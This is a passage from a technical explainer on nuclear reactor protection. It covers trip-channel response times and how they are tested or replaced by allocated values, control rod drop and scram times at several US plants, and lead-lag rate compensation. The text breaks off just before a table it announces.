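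Two of the reactors described so far have different trip powers and delays. The AP1000 analysis of a fast rod withdrawal assumes a trip at 118 per cent and a delay of 0.9 seconds, while the draft US460 table lists 115 per cent and 2.0 seconds. If both delays end when the rods begin to fall, both reactors release their rods at about 120.5 per cent power on a steady ramp of 2.7 percentage points per second. The US460 releases them at a lower power on slower ramps, and the AP1000 does so on faster ones. The US460's lower trip power therefore does not always make it act earlier. This comparison covers only the arithmetic of the trip, since the two reactors have different cores and margins.

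A limit and delay that suit one reactor may not protect another. In a general report on its analysis method, NuScale lists limits and delays only as examples and requires analysts to use the values for the particular design.

Analysts can also solve for the delay. They choose an analytical limit that leaves enough room for normal operation, then lengthen the delay until the worst transient just meets every safety limit. The result is the longest response time the equipment may have. Whether they solve for the limit or the delay, the delay in the analysis becomes a requirement for the plant, as at Comanche Peak.

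A channel can have a correct setpoint and still respond too slowly. If the channel in the pressure example slowed from 1.5 to 2 seconds, its bistable could still switch at exactly 2,370 psi in a slow calibration test. But on the ramp of 40 psi per second, the magnets might not release the rods until pressure reached 2,480 psi, which is 20 psi more than the plant model allows.

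## How slow are the sensors and electronics, and how is that checked?

In most trip channels, the sensors and electronics respond within a few tenths of a second. Channels that depend on coolant temperature take several seconds, because heat has to pass through metal before the thermometer registers it. Technicians need special tests to measure these delays, and since the 1990s US plants have replaced many of the tests with fixed values.

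### What two plants allow

Each plant lists the longest response time it allows for each trip. Seabrook Station's *Technical Requirements Manual* gives the limits for a plant in New Hampshire with a reactor built by Westinghouse. *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* gives them for Palo Verde in Arizona, whose reactors were built by Combustion Engineering.

| Trip | Seabrook | Palo Verde |
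|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux | 0.5 s | 0.55 s |
| Low coolant flow | 1.0 s | 0.58 s |
| High pressuriser pressure | 2.0 s | 1.15 s |
| Low water level in a steam generator | 2.0 s | 1.15 s |

Seabrook's overtemperature trip has separate limits of 4.0 seconds for the thermometer's lag and 2.0 seconds for the dead time of the signal processing. If the processing takes less than 2.0 seconds, engineers may approve adding the unused time to the thermometer's limit. This is harmless when the temperature rises steadily, but a lagging thermometer can take much longer to register a jump to just above the setpoint, so the transfer needs an engineer's judgement.

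### From the sensor to the logic

The equipment is usually much faster than these limits. Necci (2000), in *Response to a Request for Additional Information*, sent the NRC a detailed list for Millstone 3, a Westinghouse plant in Connecticut. It includes these parts:

| Part | Measured or typical time | Limit the plant chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressuriser pressure transmitter | 0.04–0.05 s | 0.1 s |
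| Coolant flow transmitter | up to 0.15 s | 0.2 s |
| Steam generator level transmitter | 0.26–0.35 s | 0.5 s |
| Amplifier for a thermometer | 0.11 s | 0.213 s |
| Neutron flux trip circuit | 0.065 s | 0.065 s |
| Bistable | 0.005 s | 0.005 s |
| Input relay | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Voting logic | 0.0005 s | 0.001 s |

A simple pressure channel also needs a power supply card, which has a response time limit of 0.06 seconds. Even if all its parts are at their limits, they take less than 0.19 seconds in total before the trip breakers start to open. Seabrook allows 2 seconds for its pressure trips. The comparison is rough because the plants differ, but Necci also wrote that Millstone's accident analyses left room for sensors much slower than the manufacturer specified.

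Neutron detectors add almost no delay. Neutrons entering a typical detector produce charged particles, which ionise a gas, and an electric field collects the charge almost immediately.

Pressure transmitters are a little slower. A pressure change travels along the water-filled sensing line at roughly the speed of sound, so it covers 30 metres in about 20 milliseconds. It then pushes on a diaphragm, and the oil behind it passes the pressure to a second diaphragm inside the sensor. Very little water has to move, but it takes longer to get through if dirt partly blocks the line.

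Engineers choose how much delay a filter adds, because a longer lag removes more noise. The circuit cards also add delay. The card that Millstone uses for filtering and for rate-of-change signals has built-in lags of 0.04 and 0.1 seconds, and one or both apply depending on how engineers set up the card.

Relays can be slower than the circuits that drive them. In the test circuit that Hinds built to imitate a CANDU alarm unit, the relay took 44 milliseconds, while the amplifier stages had time constants of 30, 20 and 15 milliseconds.

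Digital electronics read the sensors at intervals, so the delay depends on when the signal changes relative to a reading. Suppose a computer takes a reading every 50 milliseconds and needs one full cycle to produce a result. If the signal crosses the setpoint just before a reading, the result follows about 50 milliseconds later, but if it crosses just after one, the delay is nearly 100 milliseconds. A single test could give any figure in between, so engineers have to calculate the worst case or repeat the test many times.

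Palo Verde's limits give a rough idea of how much time a complex calculation needs. Computers there use neutron flux, control rod positions and other measurements to estimate how close the hottest fuel is to damage. Trips based on this estimate must respond within 0.75 seconds of a change in flux and 1.35 seconds of a change in rod position, compared with 0.55 seconds for the simpler flux trip.

### Why temperature channels are slowest

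The thermometers are resistance temperature detectors, fine platinum wires whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Many sit in thermowells, closed metal tubes that protect them from the pressure and force of the coolant. When the coolant warms, heat has to cross the slow-moving layer of water at the tube's surface, the tube wall, any gap between the tube and the detector, and the detector's own casing and insulation to reach the wire. Each layer has to warm up before it passes much heat to the next.

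As a first approximation, the time constant is

τ = C / G

where C is the heat needed to warm the detector and its tube by one degree, and G is the heat that flows in each second for each degree of difference from the coolant. A thicker tube increases C, and an air gap reduces G. Heat takes about a second to spread through 3 millimetres of stainless steel. In that second, a pressure wave could travel more than a kilometre through cold water.

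Millstone allows its thermometers a time constant of up to 5.5 seconds. Technicians add 10 per cent to the measured value to cover uncertainty, so a thermometer passes only if its measured time constant is 5.0 seconds or less. The plant's engineers model the thermometer as a lag and everything after it, up to the release of the rods, as dead time.

The speed of the water also affects the thermometer's response time, because faster flow carries heat through the surface layer more quickly. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) explains that tests in a cold, shut-down plant can show whether technicians installed a thermometer properly, but cannot give its response time in service. Technicians have to repeat the test at normal operating conditions to measure that.

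### Ramp tests and step tests

A slow ramp test gives the sum of the lag and the dead time, but not how much each contributes. Fast ramps can separate them in principle, but Hinds considered this difficult in practice because the answer is so sensitive to the ramp speed and setpoint.

Sudden steps of different heights work better. Let A be the height of the step divided by the distance from the starting value to the setpoint, so that a step with A = 2 goes twice as far as it needs to. A device with time constant τ and dead time d then responds after

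response time = d + τ × B, where B = −ln(1 − 1/A)

If the technician plots the response times against B, the points fall on a straight line. Its slope is τ, and its value at B = 0 is d.

For Hinds's circuit with one amplifier stage, the step tests gave a lag of 30.9 milliseconds and a dead time of 47.5 milliseconds. With these values, a step with A = 2 takes about 69 milliseconds to register, and one with A = 1.1 takes about 122. The lag and dead time add up to 78.4 milliseconds, compared with 78.2 from the ramp test.

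Circuits with two or three amplifier stages do not give an exactly straight line. According to Hinds, designers and analysts usually added the stages' time constants and treated the total as a single lag. This underestimates the delay for a large step, because a single lag starts to respond immediately, while several in series produce almost no output at first.

Hinds instead chose a line that never went below the measured response times. For the three-stage circuit, the line gave a lag of 43.5 milliseconds and a dead time of 75.4 milliseconds. The stages' time constants actually add up to 65 milliseconds, and the relay's dead time was only 44 milliseconds. The line overestimated the response times by less than 10 per cent. These results support the method, but they do not show how fast the alarm units in working reactors are.

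Different test conventions can also give different figures for the same device. At Millstone, technicians apply a step of 10 per cent of the transmitter's range and time how long the output takes to cover half of it. The manufacturer, Rosemount, quotes the time to cover 63 per cent of a full-range step. A simple lag reaches the halfway point in 0.69 of its time constant, but trails a steady ramp by the full time constant. A transmitter of this kind that takes 50 milliseconds in Millstone's test would therefore be about 72 milliseconds behind a steady ramp.

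Necci wrote that Westinghouse's safety analyses also use the halfway convention, so the plant's comparison is consistent. But an engineer who put the 50 milliseconds into the ramp formula would underestimate the overshoot.

### Testing sensors in place

Technicians have to control the input in ramp and step tests. They can do this by isolating a pressure transmitter and connecting it to a test rig. Hinds's *Measurement of the Dynamic Response of Differential Pressure Transmitters* describes a rig that applies steps of compressed air to transmitters working below 650 kilopascals (94 pounds per square inch).

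Technicians can't suddenly change the coolant temperature around a thermometer in a running reactor, so they heat the thermometer instead. Working from the plant's instrument cabinets, they send a larger current through the thermometer's platinum wire and record how the wire's resistance changes as it warms and loses heat to the coolant. The heat crosses the same layers as in normal service, but in the opposite direction. Analysts fit a model with several time constants to the resistance curve, then use it to calculate how the thermometer would respond to a change in coolant temperature.

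Noise analysis needs no test signal because turbulence constantly makes the pressure in a running plant fluctuate slightly. A slow transmitter smooths out rapid fluctuations that a fast one reproduces. Power Magazine's *Accurately measure the dynamic response of pressure instruments* describes the procedure. Engineers record about an hour of the transmitter's output, remove the steady part and sample the rest 1,000 or 2,000 times a second. They then calculate how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency and fit a model of the transmitter and its sensing line to the result.

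The method assumes that the pressure fluctuates faster than the transmitter can respond. If it doesn't, the transmitter appears slower than it is, which is an error on the safe side. A strong resonance in the pressure can make the transmitter appear faster than it is. The method also assumes that the transmitter responds in proportion to the pressure, which engineers check by looking for lopsided fluctuations.

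H. M. Hashemian, who wrote the article, runs a company that developed some of these techniques. In laboratory comparisons, 79 per cent of the noise analysis results came within 0.05 seconds of a ramp test on the same transmitter, and another 16 per cent came within 0.10 seconds. Noise analysis is therefore accurate enough to find a transmitter that has slowed by several tenths of a second, but not to reliably distinguish a response time of 0.04 seconds from one of 0.06 seconds.

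### How the delay varies between accidents

The delay in a reactor with many detectors also depends on how quickly they reach the setpoint one after another. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Application of RFSP-IST Determined Trip Delay Time to Wolsong-1 Loss of Regulation*, calculated trip delays for a CANDU reactor in South Korea. They simulated accidents in which a control failure at full power adds reactivity at a steady rate. The delay ran from the moment the first detector reached its setpoint until the shutdown system acted. For the trip on high neutron power, they obtained the following figures:

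| Reactivity added each second | Time from start of accident to trip | Trip delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pcm | 139.5 s | 2.86 s |
| 1 pcm | 31.7 s | 0.80 s |
| 10 pcm | 6.3 s | 0.27 s |
| 100 pcm | 1.16 s | 0.11 s |
| 200 pcm | 0.71 s | 0.09 s |

The delay is about 30 times longer in the slowest accident than in the fastest. Voting among the detectors is a likely reason, because when power rises slowly, the others take longer to reach the setpoint after the first one does.

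However, power would rise less during the longer delay. The setpoint is 116.2 per cent of normal power. At the average speed of each rise, power would climb about 0.3 percentage points during the 2.86-second delay and 2.5 points during the 0.09-second one.

Chung and colleagues also calculated delays of 0.45 to 0.64 seconds for a trip on the rate of change of power. All their results were within 55 milliseconds of those from an older program. For the slowest accident, they put both programs' delays, 2.860 and 2.882 seconds, into a model of the fuel. The peak cladding temperatures were 375.02°C and 375.03°C. This agreement supports replacing the old program with the new one, but neither set of delays was measured on the reactor.

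### Why the industry wanted fewer tests

In the 1970s, the NRC extended response time checks to the sensors themselves because of concern that they might become slower with age (Cain and Foster, 1977, *A Practical Means for Pressure Transducer Response Verification*). Plants later tested their channels in rotation, and at Millstone each transmitter was tested only once every three or four refuellings.

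Green, Khan and Sullivan (1994) argued for dropping selected response time tests in *System Analyses for Elimination of Selected Response Time Testing Requirements*, written for the owners of boiling water reactors, whose coolant boils in the core. They estimated that this would save 1,500 to 2,600 hours of work in each refuelling outage. They also argued that the tests could make a plant less safe, because testing disabled one division of the safety systems for one to three days and technicians sometimes set off safety equipment by accident while installing temporary wiring.

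The main evidence that plants could do without the tests came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body. For its report NP-7243, EPRI collected more than 4,200 response time measurements from 39 nuclear plants, covering over 2,100 pressure transmitters and switches. The Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that proposes changes to standard licence conditions, summarised the findings in *Revise Response Time Testing Definition* (2017). None of the measurements showed a response time failure. Plants had replaced several faulty transmitters, but they had found the faults through channel comparisons, calibration or other routine tests.

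EPRI also analysed how 17 types of sensor could fail. It concluded that most faults that slow a sensor also change its steady reading, so a calibration would reveal them.

The measurements are good evidence that serious slowing was rare. If they were independent, finding no failures in 4,200 would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,400 with 95 per cent confidence. However, EPRI had only about two measurements per device. If a failure meant exceeding the plant's limit, a sensor could also have slowed a lot without counting as a failure. EPRI acknowledged that the faulty transmitters might have slowed before plants replaced them.

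The International Society of Automation reached a similar conclusion about pressure sensors but not about thermometers. The preface to its *Performance Monitoring for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrument Channels in Nuclear Power Plants* (2002) reports that response times had changed very little between tests, and that research had found few ways for some pressure sensors and electronics to slow down. The same research confirmed that thermometers still needed regular tests.

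### How fixed values replaced measurements

Allocated values are approved response times that replace regular tests. In the mid-1990s, the NRC accepted them for the sensors EPRI had analysed and for 12 more types, based on the Westinghouse report WCAP-13632. In 1998 it accepted WCAP-14036, which covered the electronics. For that report, engineers measured the response times of some circuit boards with deliberately degraded parts and calculated upper limits for other equipment.

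TSTF's *Revise Bases for SRs 3.3.1.16 and 3.3.2.10* (1999) proposed adding allocated values to the standard licence conditions. Its log of discussions shows that in October 1997, NRC instrument specialists were "greatly concerned" about allowing plants to verify a response time instead of measuring it. In August 1998, the NRC staff proposed that any value based on old measurements should meet a 95 per cent standard with 95 per cent confidence.

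The 1999 version does not include that condition, but it requires plants to confirm an allocated value before a component enters service and again after any maintenance that could slow the component, such as replacing a transmitter's sensing assembly.

Millstone's engineers tried the statistical approach and abandoned it. When the NRC asked for their analysis, Necci replied that they had too few measurements of each transmitter. With so few, the safety factor had to be so large that some calculated response times were slower than the manufacturer's specification. The engineers instead took the slowest measurement in each group and added about 50 per cent, without exceeding that specification.

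They didn't want a much higher value, because technicians would use it to judge whether a new transmitter was working properly. Good spares might fail the test if the value were lower. This is a sensible way to set an acceptance limit, but it does not show what proportion of transmitters will meet it. In 2000, the NRC did require the 95 per cent standard when plants built by Combustion Engineering used statistics to set their values.

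For boiling water reactors, Green and colleagues also concluded in a survey that technicians could reasonably be expected to notice an instrument responding 5 seconds late during other tests. Any delay too short to notice would therefore be under 5 seconds, which they argued would have little effect on safety.

In a review for the NRC, *Review of BWR Owners' Group Licensing Topical Report NEDO-32291*, Collins (1994) assessed the effect of a 5-second delay. The response time limits for the high reactor pressure trip were then between 0.33 and 0.55 seconds. Collins estimated that the delay would use up 10 to 15 psi of the normal 80 to 100 psi margin. The loss is small because this trip is mainly a backup, and in most events that raise the pressure, another signal trips the reactor first.

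The same reasoning would fail for a trip that has to stop a fast rise by itself. In the earlier invented example, pressure rises at 40 psi per second, so a 5-second delay would add 200 psi. Collins accepted most of the proposal but required individual plants to do further analysis in two cases: the high-pressure trip at plants that relied on it at low power, and the closing of the main steam valves when instruments detect high radiation.

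### The NRC's conditions for replacement parts

As the approved components became obsolete, plants had to ask the NRC to approve each new type or go back to testing. The task force's proposal TSTF-569 allowed them to assess new types themselves with a standard method. The NRC accepted it in August 2019, and Vistra OpCo, which owns Comanche Peak, later applied to use it.

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* sets out what engineers must do for a new pressure transmitter:

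- They review any response time measurements and past faults.
- They analyse how each part could fail, and whether a failure that slows the transmitter would also change its reading.
- They identify any failures that other tests could miss and find another way to deal with them.
- They compare the transmitter with types that EPRI or the later industry reports have already analysed, and do more analysis or testing where it differs.

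The method covers pressure sensors at Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants, but electronics only at Westinghouse plants. It does not cover thermometers. The NRC noted that it had never approved EPRI's general method, although it had approved reports that applied the method to particular equipment. Plants that assess a component under TSTF-569 therefore have to follow the method in that proposal.

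### What a calibration can miss

A slow transmitter can pass a calibration because the technician waits for its reading to settle. EPRI found a few faults that calibration could miss this way, and later sources describe others.

| Cause of slowing | Why a calibration may miss it | How plants can find or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil leaking from the sensor | Early on, the reading may change very little | Track small shifts in the reading over time |
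| Damage to the thin capillary tube on some sensors | A narrowed tube still passes on a steady pressure | Test the response after installation and after work that could damage the tube |
| Wrong setting on an adjustable damping control | Damping changes the speed but not the settled value | Lock the control, or test the response after each calibration |
| Partly blocked sensing line | Technicians usually isolate the transmitter from the line | Use noise analysis while the plant is running |
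| Digital processor running slowly | The result is correct but late | Check that the device's self-tests would detect it |

EPRI's recommendations cover the leaking oil, the capillary tubes and the damping. EPRI also advised plants to test the response of every new or refurbished transmitter before installing it. The NRC still supports these recommendations but lets plants decide which ones apply to their equipment.

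Plants found the oil leaks in one manufacturer's transmitters in the late 1980s. Power Magazine reports that when a coolant pump stopped at one plant, a flow transmitter followed the falling flow immediately, while another that had lost oil responded extremely slowly. The manufacturer later corrected the fault.

Blocked sensing lines are harder to detect, because a response test on the isolated transmitter would miss them. Hashemian reports noise measurements on 16 transmitters over five years. One channel became about 30 per cent slower after three years because of a blockage in its line. According to Hashemian, blocked lines slow pressure channels more often than transmitter faults do.

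The NRC warned that some faults slow a microprocessor without stopping it. It told plants to consider whether a new component's self-tests would detect such a fault and alert the operators.

The same percentage slowdown matters more in a sensor that was slow to begin with. If a pressure transmitter with a 50-millisecond response time slows by 30 per cent, it adds only 15 milliseconds to a channel that may have more than a second to spare. The same percentage would add 1.2 seconds to a thermometer with a 4-second time constant, which would put it over the limit at Seabrook.

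## How does control rod insertion time become margin?

Slow control rods use up margin just as a slow sensor does. The accident analysis assumes an insertion time, and the plant must show that its rods are at least that fast. Pressurised water reactors must meet a fixed time limit. Boiling water reactors also have time limits, but their operators may run the fuel closer to its thermal limits if tests show that the rods are faster than required.

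### From release to full insertion

In a pressurised water reactor, the rods fall once the magnetic field in the gripper coils has decayed. The water in their guide tubes and the coolant flowing up through the core slow them. Near the bottom, each tube narrows into a section called the dashpot, where the rod has to squeeze water out as it enters, which cushions the landing. At the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, the dashpot begins about 30 rod-drive steps from the bottom, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 96-01* (1996). Each step is 1.59 centimetres, so the dashpot slows the rod over about the last 48 centimetres of its fall, in a core 3.7 metres high.

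The rods of a boiling water reactor are cross-shaped blades that enter from below, so pressurized water has to push them in against gravity. PBAPS (2007), the safety report for the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania, requires the hydraulic system to have enough energy to insert the rods during accidents. While the reactor runs, electrically powered pilot valves maintain the air pressure that keeps the scram valves shut. A trip cuts the power, the air escapes, the scram valves open, and the water drives the rods up.

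### Why the first part of the travel does little

A control rod has the most effect where neutrons are plentiful and likely to cause further fissions. Neutrons are more plentiful and more likely to cause fissions near the middle of the core, because many neutrons near the ends leak out. The effect of each centimetre of rod is roughly proportional to the square of the neutron flux at that height.

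In an idealised core, the flux follows half a sine wave from top to bottom and the rods do not change its shape. A rod that has covered a fraction x of its travel has then had this share of its full effect on reactivity:

x − sin(2πx) / 2π

| Share of the travel | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

On a graph, these values form an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. The real curve depends on where the core produces its power and, as with the NIST reactor's control arms, on where the rods start.

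The last few centimetres matter as little as the first. NRC staff examined cases in which rods in boiling water reactors had stopped six inches (15 centimetres) short of full insertion. They concluded that if every rod did this, the lost reactivity would be less than if the single most effective rod stayed fully out. Six inches is about 4 per cent of the travel, and under the idealised formula, 200 rods that all stopped there would together lose only a tenth of one rod's effect.

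Total insertion time can therefore be misleading. Suppose power is rising by 2 percentage points per second and stops rising when the rods are a quarter of the way in. The rods at plants A and B both take 2.4 seconds to go all the way in. Plant A's rods cover the first half of the travel in 0.8 seconds and the second half in 1.6, while plant B's take 1.6 seconds and then 0.8. If the speed is steady within each half, plant A's rods reach the quarter point after 0.4 seconds and plant B's after 0.8. Power therefore rises for 0.4 seconds longer at plant B and peaks 0.8 percentage points higher.

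### The drop time limit in pressurised water reactors

Cook Nuclear Plant's *Limiting Conditions for Operation and Surveillance Requirements*, in a version from about 2004, requires each control rod in a Westinghouse reactor in Michigan to fall from fully withdrawn to the dashpot within 2.4 seconds. The measurement starts when the voltage of the stationary gripper coils begins to decay, roughly when the official response time ends, so the 2.4 seconds include the decay of the magnetic field.

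The measurement ends at the dashpot, so it also leaves out the slow final stretch. This makes little difference to the reactivity, because a rod in the idealised core has had almost 99 per cent of its effect by the time it enters a dashpot as long as Wolf Creek's.

Technicians at Cook had to time the drop of every rod at least once every 18 months, and also whenever the reactor vessel's head had been removed, as it is for refueling. They also had to retest individual rods after any work on the drives that could affect the drop time. During the tests, the coolant had to be at 500°F (260°C) or above with all the coolant pumps running, so that the rods fell as they would in a real trip. If a rod was too slow, the operators could not start the reactor until they had fixed the problem.

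The 2.4-second limit matches the drop time in Cook's accident analysis. If the rods fall in 1.8 seconds, the reactor has more margin than the analysis shows. The operators cannot use that extra margin to raise a setpoint unless the analysts redo their calculation.

Analysts also assume that the most effective rod stays fully out of the core. This assumption covers one stuck rod but not a fault that slows every rod, so the plant also needs the drop time limit.

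### Rods that stopped short

A drop time test can miss a rod that stops inside the dashpot. In December 1995, South Texas Unit 1 tripped from full power and three rods stopped six steps from the bottom. A fourth did the same in later tests. The NRC reported that the rods' times to the dashpot had not changed significantly. However, the test recordings showed that the affected rods failed to bounce on the spring that normally stops them at the bottom.

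The following month, operators at Wolf Creek shut the reactor down from 80 per cent power, and five rods stopped between 6 and 18 steps from the bottom. These five and three others failed to insert fully in later tests with cold water. One of the eight stopped at 90 steps and took two hours to sink to 30.

At both plants, most of the affected rods stopped so near the bottom that little reactivity was lost. In the idealised core, a rod that stops 18 steps from the bottom still has 99.7 per cent of its effect, while one that stops 90 steps from the bottom loses nearly 30 per cent. The NRC found that most tests showed enough reactivity to keep the reactor shut down, but was concerned that the events could be early signs of more serious binding.

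The affected rods at both plants were in fuel that had already produced a lot of energy. *Experience with incomplete control rod insertion in fuel* attributes such cases to guide tubes that bend enough to stop a rod in some heavily used fuel assemblies.

In March 1996, the NRC asked all owners of Westinghouse plants to tell their operators about the events and promptly determine whether their rods still worked properly. It also asked them to measure drop times and bounce during every sufficiently long outage for the rest of the year, and to check after each trip that all the rods had gone in fully. The owners had to report in writing, under oath, within 30 days.

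### How boiling water reactors use measured scram times

In a boiling water reactor, power can rise quickly if the turbine stops taking steam and the valves that should divert the steam fail to open. Pressure rises and collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core. The liquid water that replaces them is denser and slows more neutrons, so power climbs until the control rods bring it down.

The NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011) explains that heat moves from the fuel to the coolant with a time constant of 6 to 7 seconds. A brief spike in fission power therefore has little effect on the cladding. If the rods insert too slowly to keep the spike brief, more heat reaches the cladding and the fuel comes closer to overheating.

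Engineers measure that closeness with the critical power ratio. A fuel bundle's critical power is the power at which boiling somewhere in the bundle stops cooling the cladding steadily. To find it, General Electric built full-size bundles with electrically heated rods and slowly raised the power until a rod's surface temperature began to swing by about 25°F (14°C). The critical power ratio is the critical power divided by the bundle's actual power, so margin shrinks as the ratio falls toward 1.

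The reactor has a safety limit slightly above 1, to allow for uncertainty in the calculation. In normal operation, the ratio has to stay above a higher operating limit:

operating limit = safety limit + largest fall in the ratio during an expected transient

Slower rods let the critical power ratio fall further during a transient, so its operating limit has to be higher, and the hottest bundles have to run at lower power. The plant therefore allows for slow rods by starting each transient further from the safety limit, and the trip setpoint can stay the same.

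### What faster rods gain at Peach Bottom

Constellation's *Core Operating Limits Report for Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Unit 3* shows how the operator applied this method during the reactor's 25th fuel cycle. The reactor has since begun its next cycle, and the NRC released the report for that cycle, *Issuance of the Core Operating Limits Report for Reload 25, Cycle 26*, in November 2025.

For Cycle 25, Constellation's engineers combined the results of scram tests into a number called tau. It is 1 for the slow rods assumed in one set of limits and 0 for the fast rods assumed in the other. They measured the time to notch 36, which is about a quarter of the way in, so a delay near the end of the travel did not affect tau. Between 0 and 1, they found the operating limit by linear interpolation:

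operating limit = fast-rod limit + tau × (slow-rod limit − fast-rod limit)

The safety limit was 1.10 with both recirculation loops running. With equipment in its normal state, the slow-rod operating limit was 1.42 throughout the cycle. The fast-rod limit was 1.37 until the fuel had produced 3,277 megawatt-days per short ton, and 1.34 after that. The table applies these limits to an invented bundle with a critical power of 10 megawatts.

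| Rod speed | Tau | Limit early in the cycle | Highest bundle power | Limit later | Highest bundle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1.42 | 7.04 MW | 1.42 | 7.04 MW |
| Midway | 0.5 | 1.395 | 7.17 MW | 1.38 | 7.25 MW |
| Fast | 0 | 1.37 | 7.30 MW | 1.34 | 7.46 MW |

With fast rods, the bundle could produce 3.6 per cent more power early in the cycle and 6 per cent more later. The whole reactor still could not exceed its full power of 4,016 megawatts, so the benefit was more freedom in how the engineers arranged the fuel and distributed power among the bundles.

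Some of the difference between 1.42 and 1.37 may come from a less pessimistic calculation rather than from faster rods. The fast-rod limits may rely on a statistical method, described in the NRC manual, that applies the 95 per cent standard to the fall in the ratio. Plants may use this method only if their measured scram times are consistent with those in the analysis.

Faster rods did not always help. When the turbine bypass system was out of service, the limit early in the cycle was 1.45 for both fast and slow rods, probably because rod speed hardly affected the event that set it. Later in the cycle, fast rods lowered the limit for the same condition from 1.45 to 1.37.

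### Slow scrams at Brunswick

In the early 1990s, rubber diaphragms in the pilot valves of several boiling water reactors became brittle. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 94-71* (1994) describes a case at Pilgrim Station in Massachusetts. In April 1994, a routine test there found a rod that exceeded the 7-second limit for full insertion and several others that had slowed noticeably. The plant shut down five days later to replace the diaphragms for about 20 rods. The diaphragms in five of the valves had hardened severely.

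Many plants then changed to diaphragms made of Viton, a different synthetic rubber, but these stuck to the valves' brass seats and caused another delay. When Vermont Yankee scrammed in December 1995, its rods took 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to reach 5 per cent insertion than they had in April, although they were still within the limit.

NRC (1996) reported a more serious case at Brunswick Unit 1 in North Carolina. The limit on the average time to 5 per cent insertion was 0.358 seconds, and the average during a scram in September 1995 was about 0.304 seconds. On 20 January 1996, technicians tested 14 rods, and 12 exceeded the limit by about 0.043 seconds. A pilot valve from one of the slow rods took 0.055 to 0.120 seconds longer than normal to release its air.

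Two days later the technicians began testing another group. The first five rods had also slowed, and the plant's managers decided to shut down. Operators scrammed the reactor from 28 per cent power on 23 January, and the average insertion time for 79 more rods was about 0.380 seconds.

The rods therefore took about 76 milliseconds, or 25 per cent, longer to reach 5 per cent insertion than in September. Rods inserted that far have almost no effect on reactivity, but the time they take to get there shows how promptly they start to move. If a valve opens 76 milliseconds late and the rod then moves at its usual speed, the rod reaches every later position 76 milliseconds late. A test of full insertion against a limit like Pilgrim's 7 seconds could easily miss this delay, because it is only about 1 per cent of the total.

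Brunswick tested its rods every 120 days, as its licence required, and they slowed beyond the limit between two tests. A pilot valve can stick without any sign during normal operation, because it does not have to release its air until a scram. A sticking valve is therefore harder to detect than most slow sensors, whose faults usually also affect their steady readings.

The NRC alerted all owners of boiling water reactors three days after the shutdown. It advised them to consider whether their own plants could have the same problem, but did not require them to act or reply. Brunswick was the first plant to exceed the limit on average insertion time for this reason. At the other plants that had noticed the trend, the rods had slowed by only 20 to 30 milliseconds after about six months.

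## How does a rate-compensated trip act earlier on a fast ramp?

A rate-compensated trip adds a term for the signal's rate of change to the signal, then compares the sum with the setpoint. The faster the variable rises, the larger the term and the earlier the trip. This can remove much of the extra overshoot on fast ramps, so engineers can leave the setpoint high enough for normal operation and still stop those ramps in time.

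Other trips respond only to the change, not the level. Both these and rate-compensated trips react more strongly to noise than an ordinary trip, and both can shut down a reactor over a rise that would have stopped by itself.

### Lead-lag compensation

Engineers usually write the compensation as

(1 + τ1·s) / (1 + τ2·s)

Here s means "take the rate of change", and τ1 and τ2 are time constants in seconds. The upper part, called the lead, adds τ1 times the signal's rate of change to the signal x. On a ramp of r per second, this gives

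x + r × τ1

This is the value the variable will reach τ1 seconds later if the ramp continues. The lower part is an ordinary lag, which limits how strongly the circuit amplifies noise. On a steady ramp it holds the output back by r × τ2, so that

output = x + r × (τ1 − τ2)

If τ1 is larger than τ2, the output leads the variable by τ1 − τ2 seconds. On a ramp of rate r, the bistable switches while the input signal is still r × (τ1 − τ2) below the setpoint, which has the same effect as lowering the setpoint by that amount. The reduction is proportional to r and disappears when the variable is steady.

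The head start takes time to develop. At a time t after the ramp begins, it is

r × (τ1 − τ2) × (1 − e^(−t/τ2))

It is almost complete after four lag time constants, so a shorter τ2 makes the compensation take effect sooner.

The channel still has its own delays. If the sensor has a lag τ and the rest of the channel has a dead time d, then on a long ramp

true value when the trip signal takes effect = setpoint + r × (τ + d + τ2 − τ1)

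Engineers can choose the time constants so that τ1 − τ2 equals τ + d. The bracket is then zero, and the trip takes effect at the setpoint however fast the ramp is. In the earlier invented example, with a setpoint of 110 per cent and a total delay of 1 second, the magnets released the rods at 112 per cent on a long ramp of 2 points per second and at 120 per cent on a long ramp of 10 points per second. With a lead of 1.2 seconds and a lag of 0.2 seconds, they release the rods at 110 per cent on both ramps. Power can still rise while the rods fall, unless the lead is long enough to cover that time too.

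If τ1 equals the sensor's own lag, the two cancel exactly and leave only the shorter lag τ2. This works for any change in the signal, not only ramps. But it requires an accurate value for the sensor's lag, and a sensor that slows with age will no longer match the circuit.

The NRC's *Westinghouse Four-Loop Design Transients*, a chapter of a training manual, gives an example for falling steam pressure. The circuit has a lead of 50 seconds and a lag of 5 seconds, so its output eventually runs 45 seconds ahead of the actual pressure. On a steady fall, the output reaches 400 pounds per square inch (psi) after 25 seconds, and the actual pressure reaches it after 70. A bistable with a setpoint of 600 psi switches when the actual pressure is still about 875 psi. Together with high steam flow, this signal starts emergency water injection into the reactor.

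Normal steam pressure in the same plant is 792 psi at full load. A fixed setpoint of 875 psi would be useless because it would produce a signal whenever the plant ran at full load. The compensated circuit can act at 875 psi during a rapid fall without acting at a steady 792 psi.

### Compensation for an exponential rise

When power grows exponentially with period T, its rate of change is always x/T. The lead therefore multiplies the signal by (1 + τ1/T), and the lag divides it by (1 + τ2/T). Combined with the earlier formula for an exponential rise, this gives

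true value when the trip signal takes effect = setpoint × (1 + τ/T) × (1 + τ2/T) / (1 + τ1/T) × e^(d/T)

The table uses the earlier invented example, which has a sensor lag of 0.5 seconds and a dead time of 2 seconds, and adds a circuit with a lead of 3 seconds and a lag of 0.5 seconds. On a steady ramp, this circuit cancels the whole delay.

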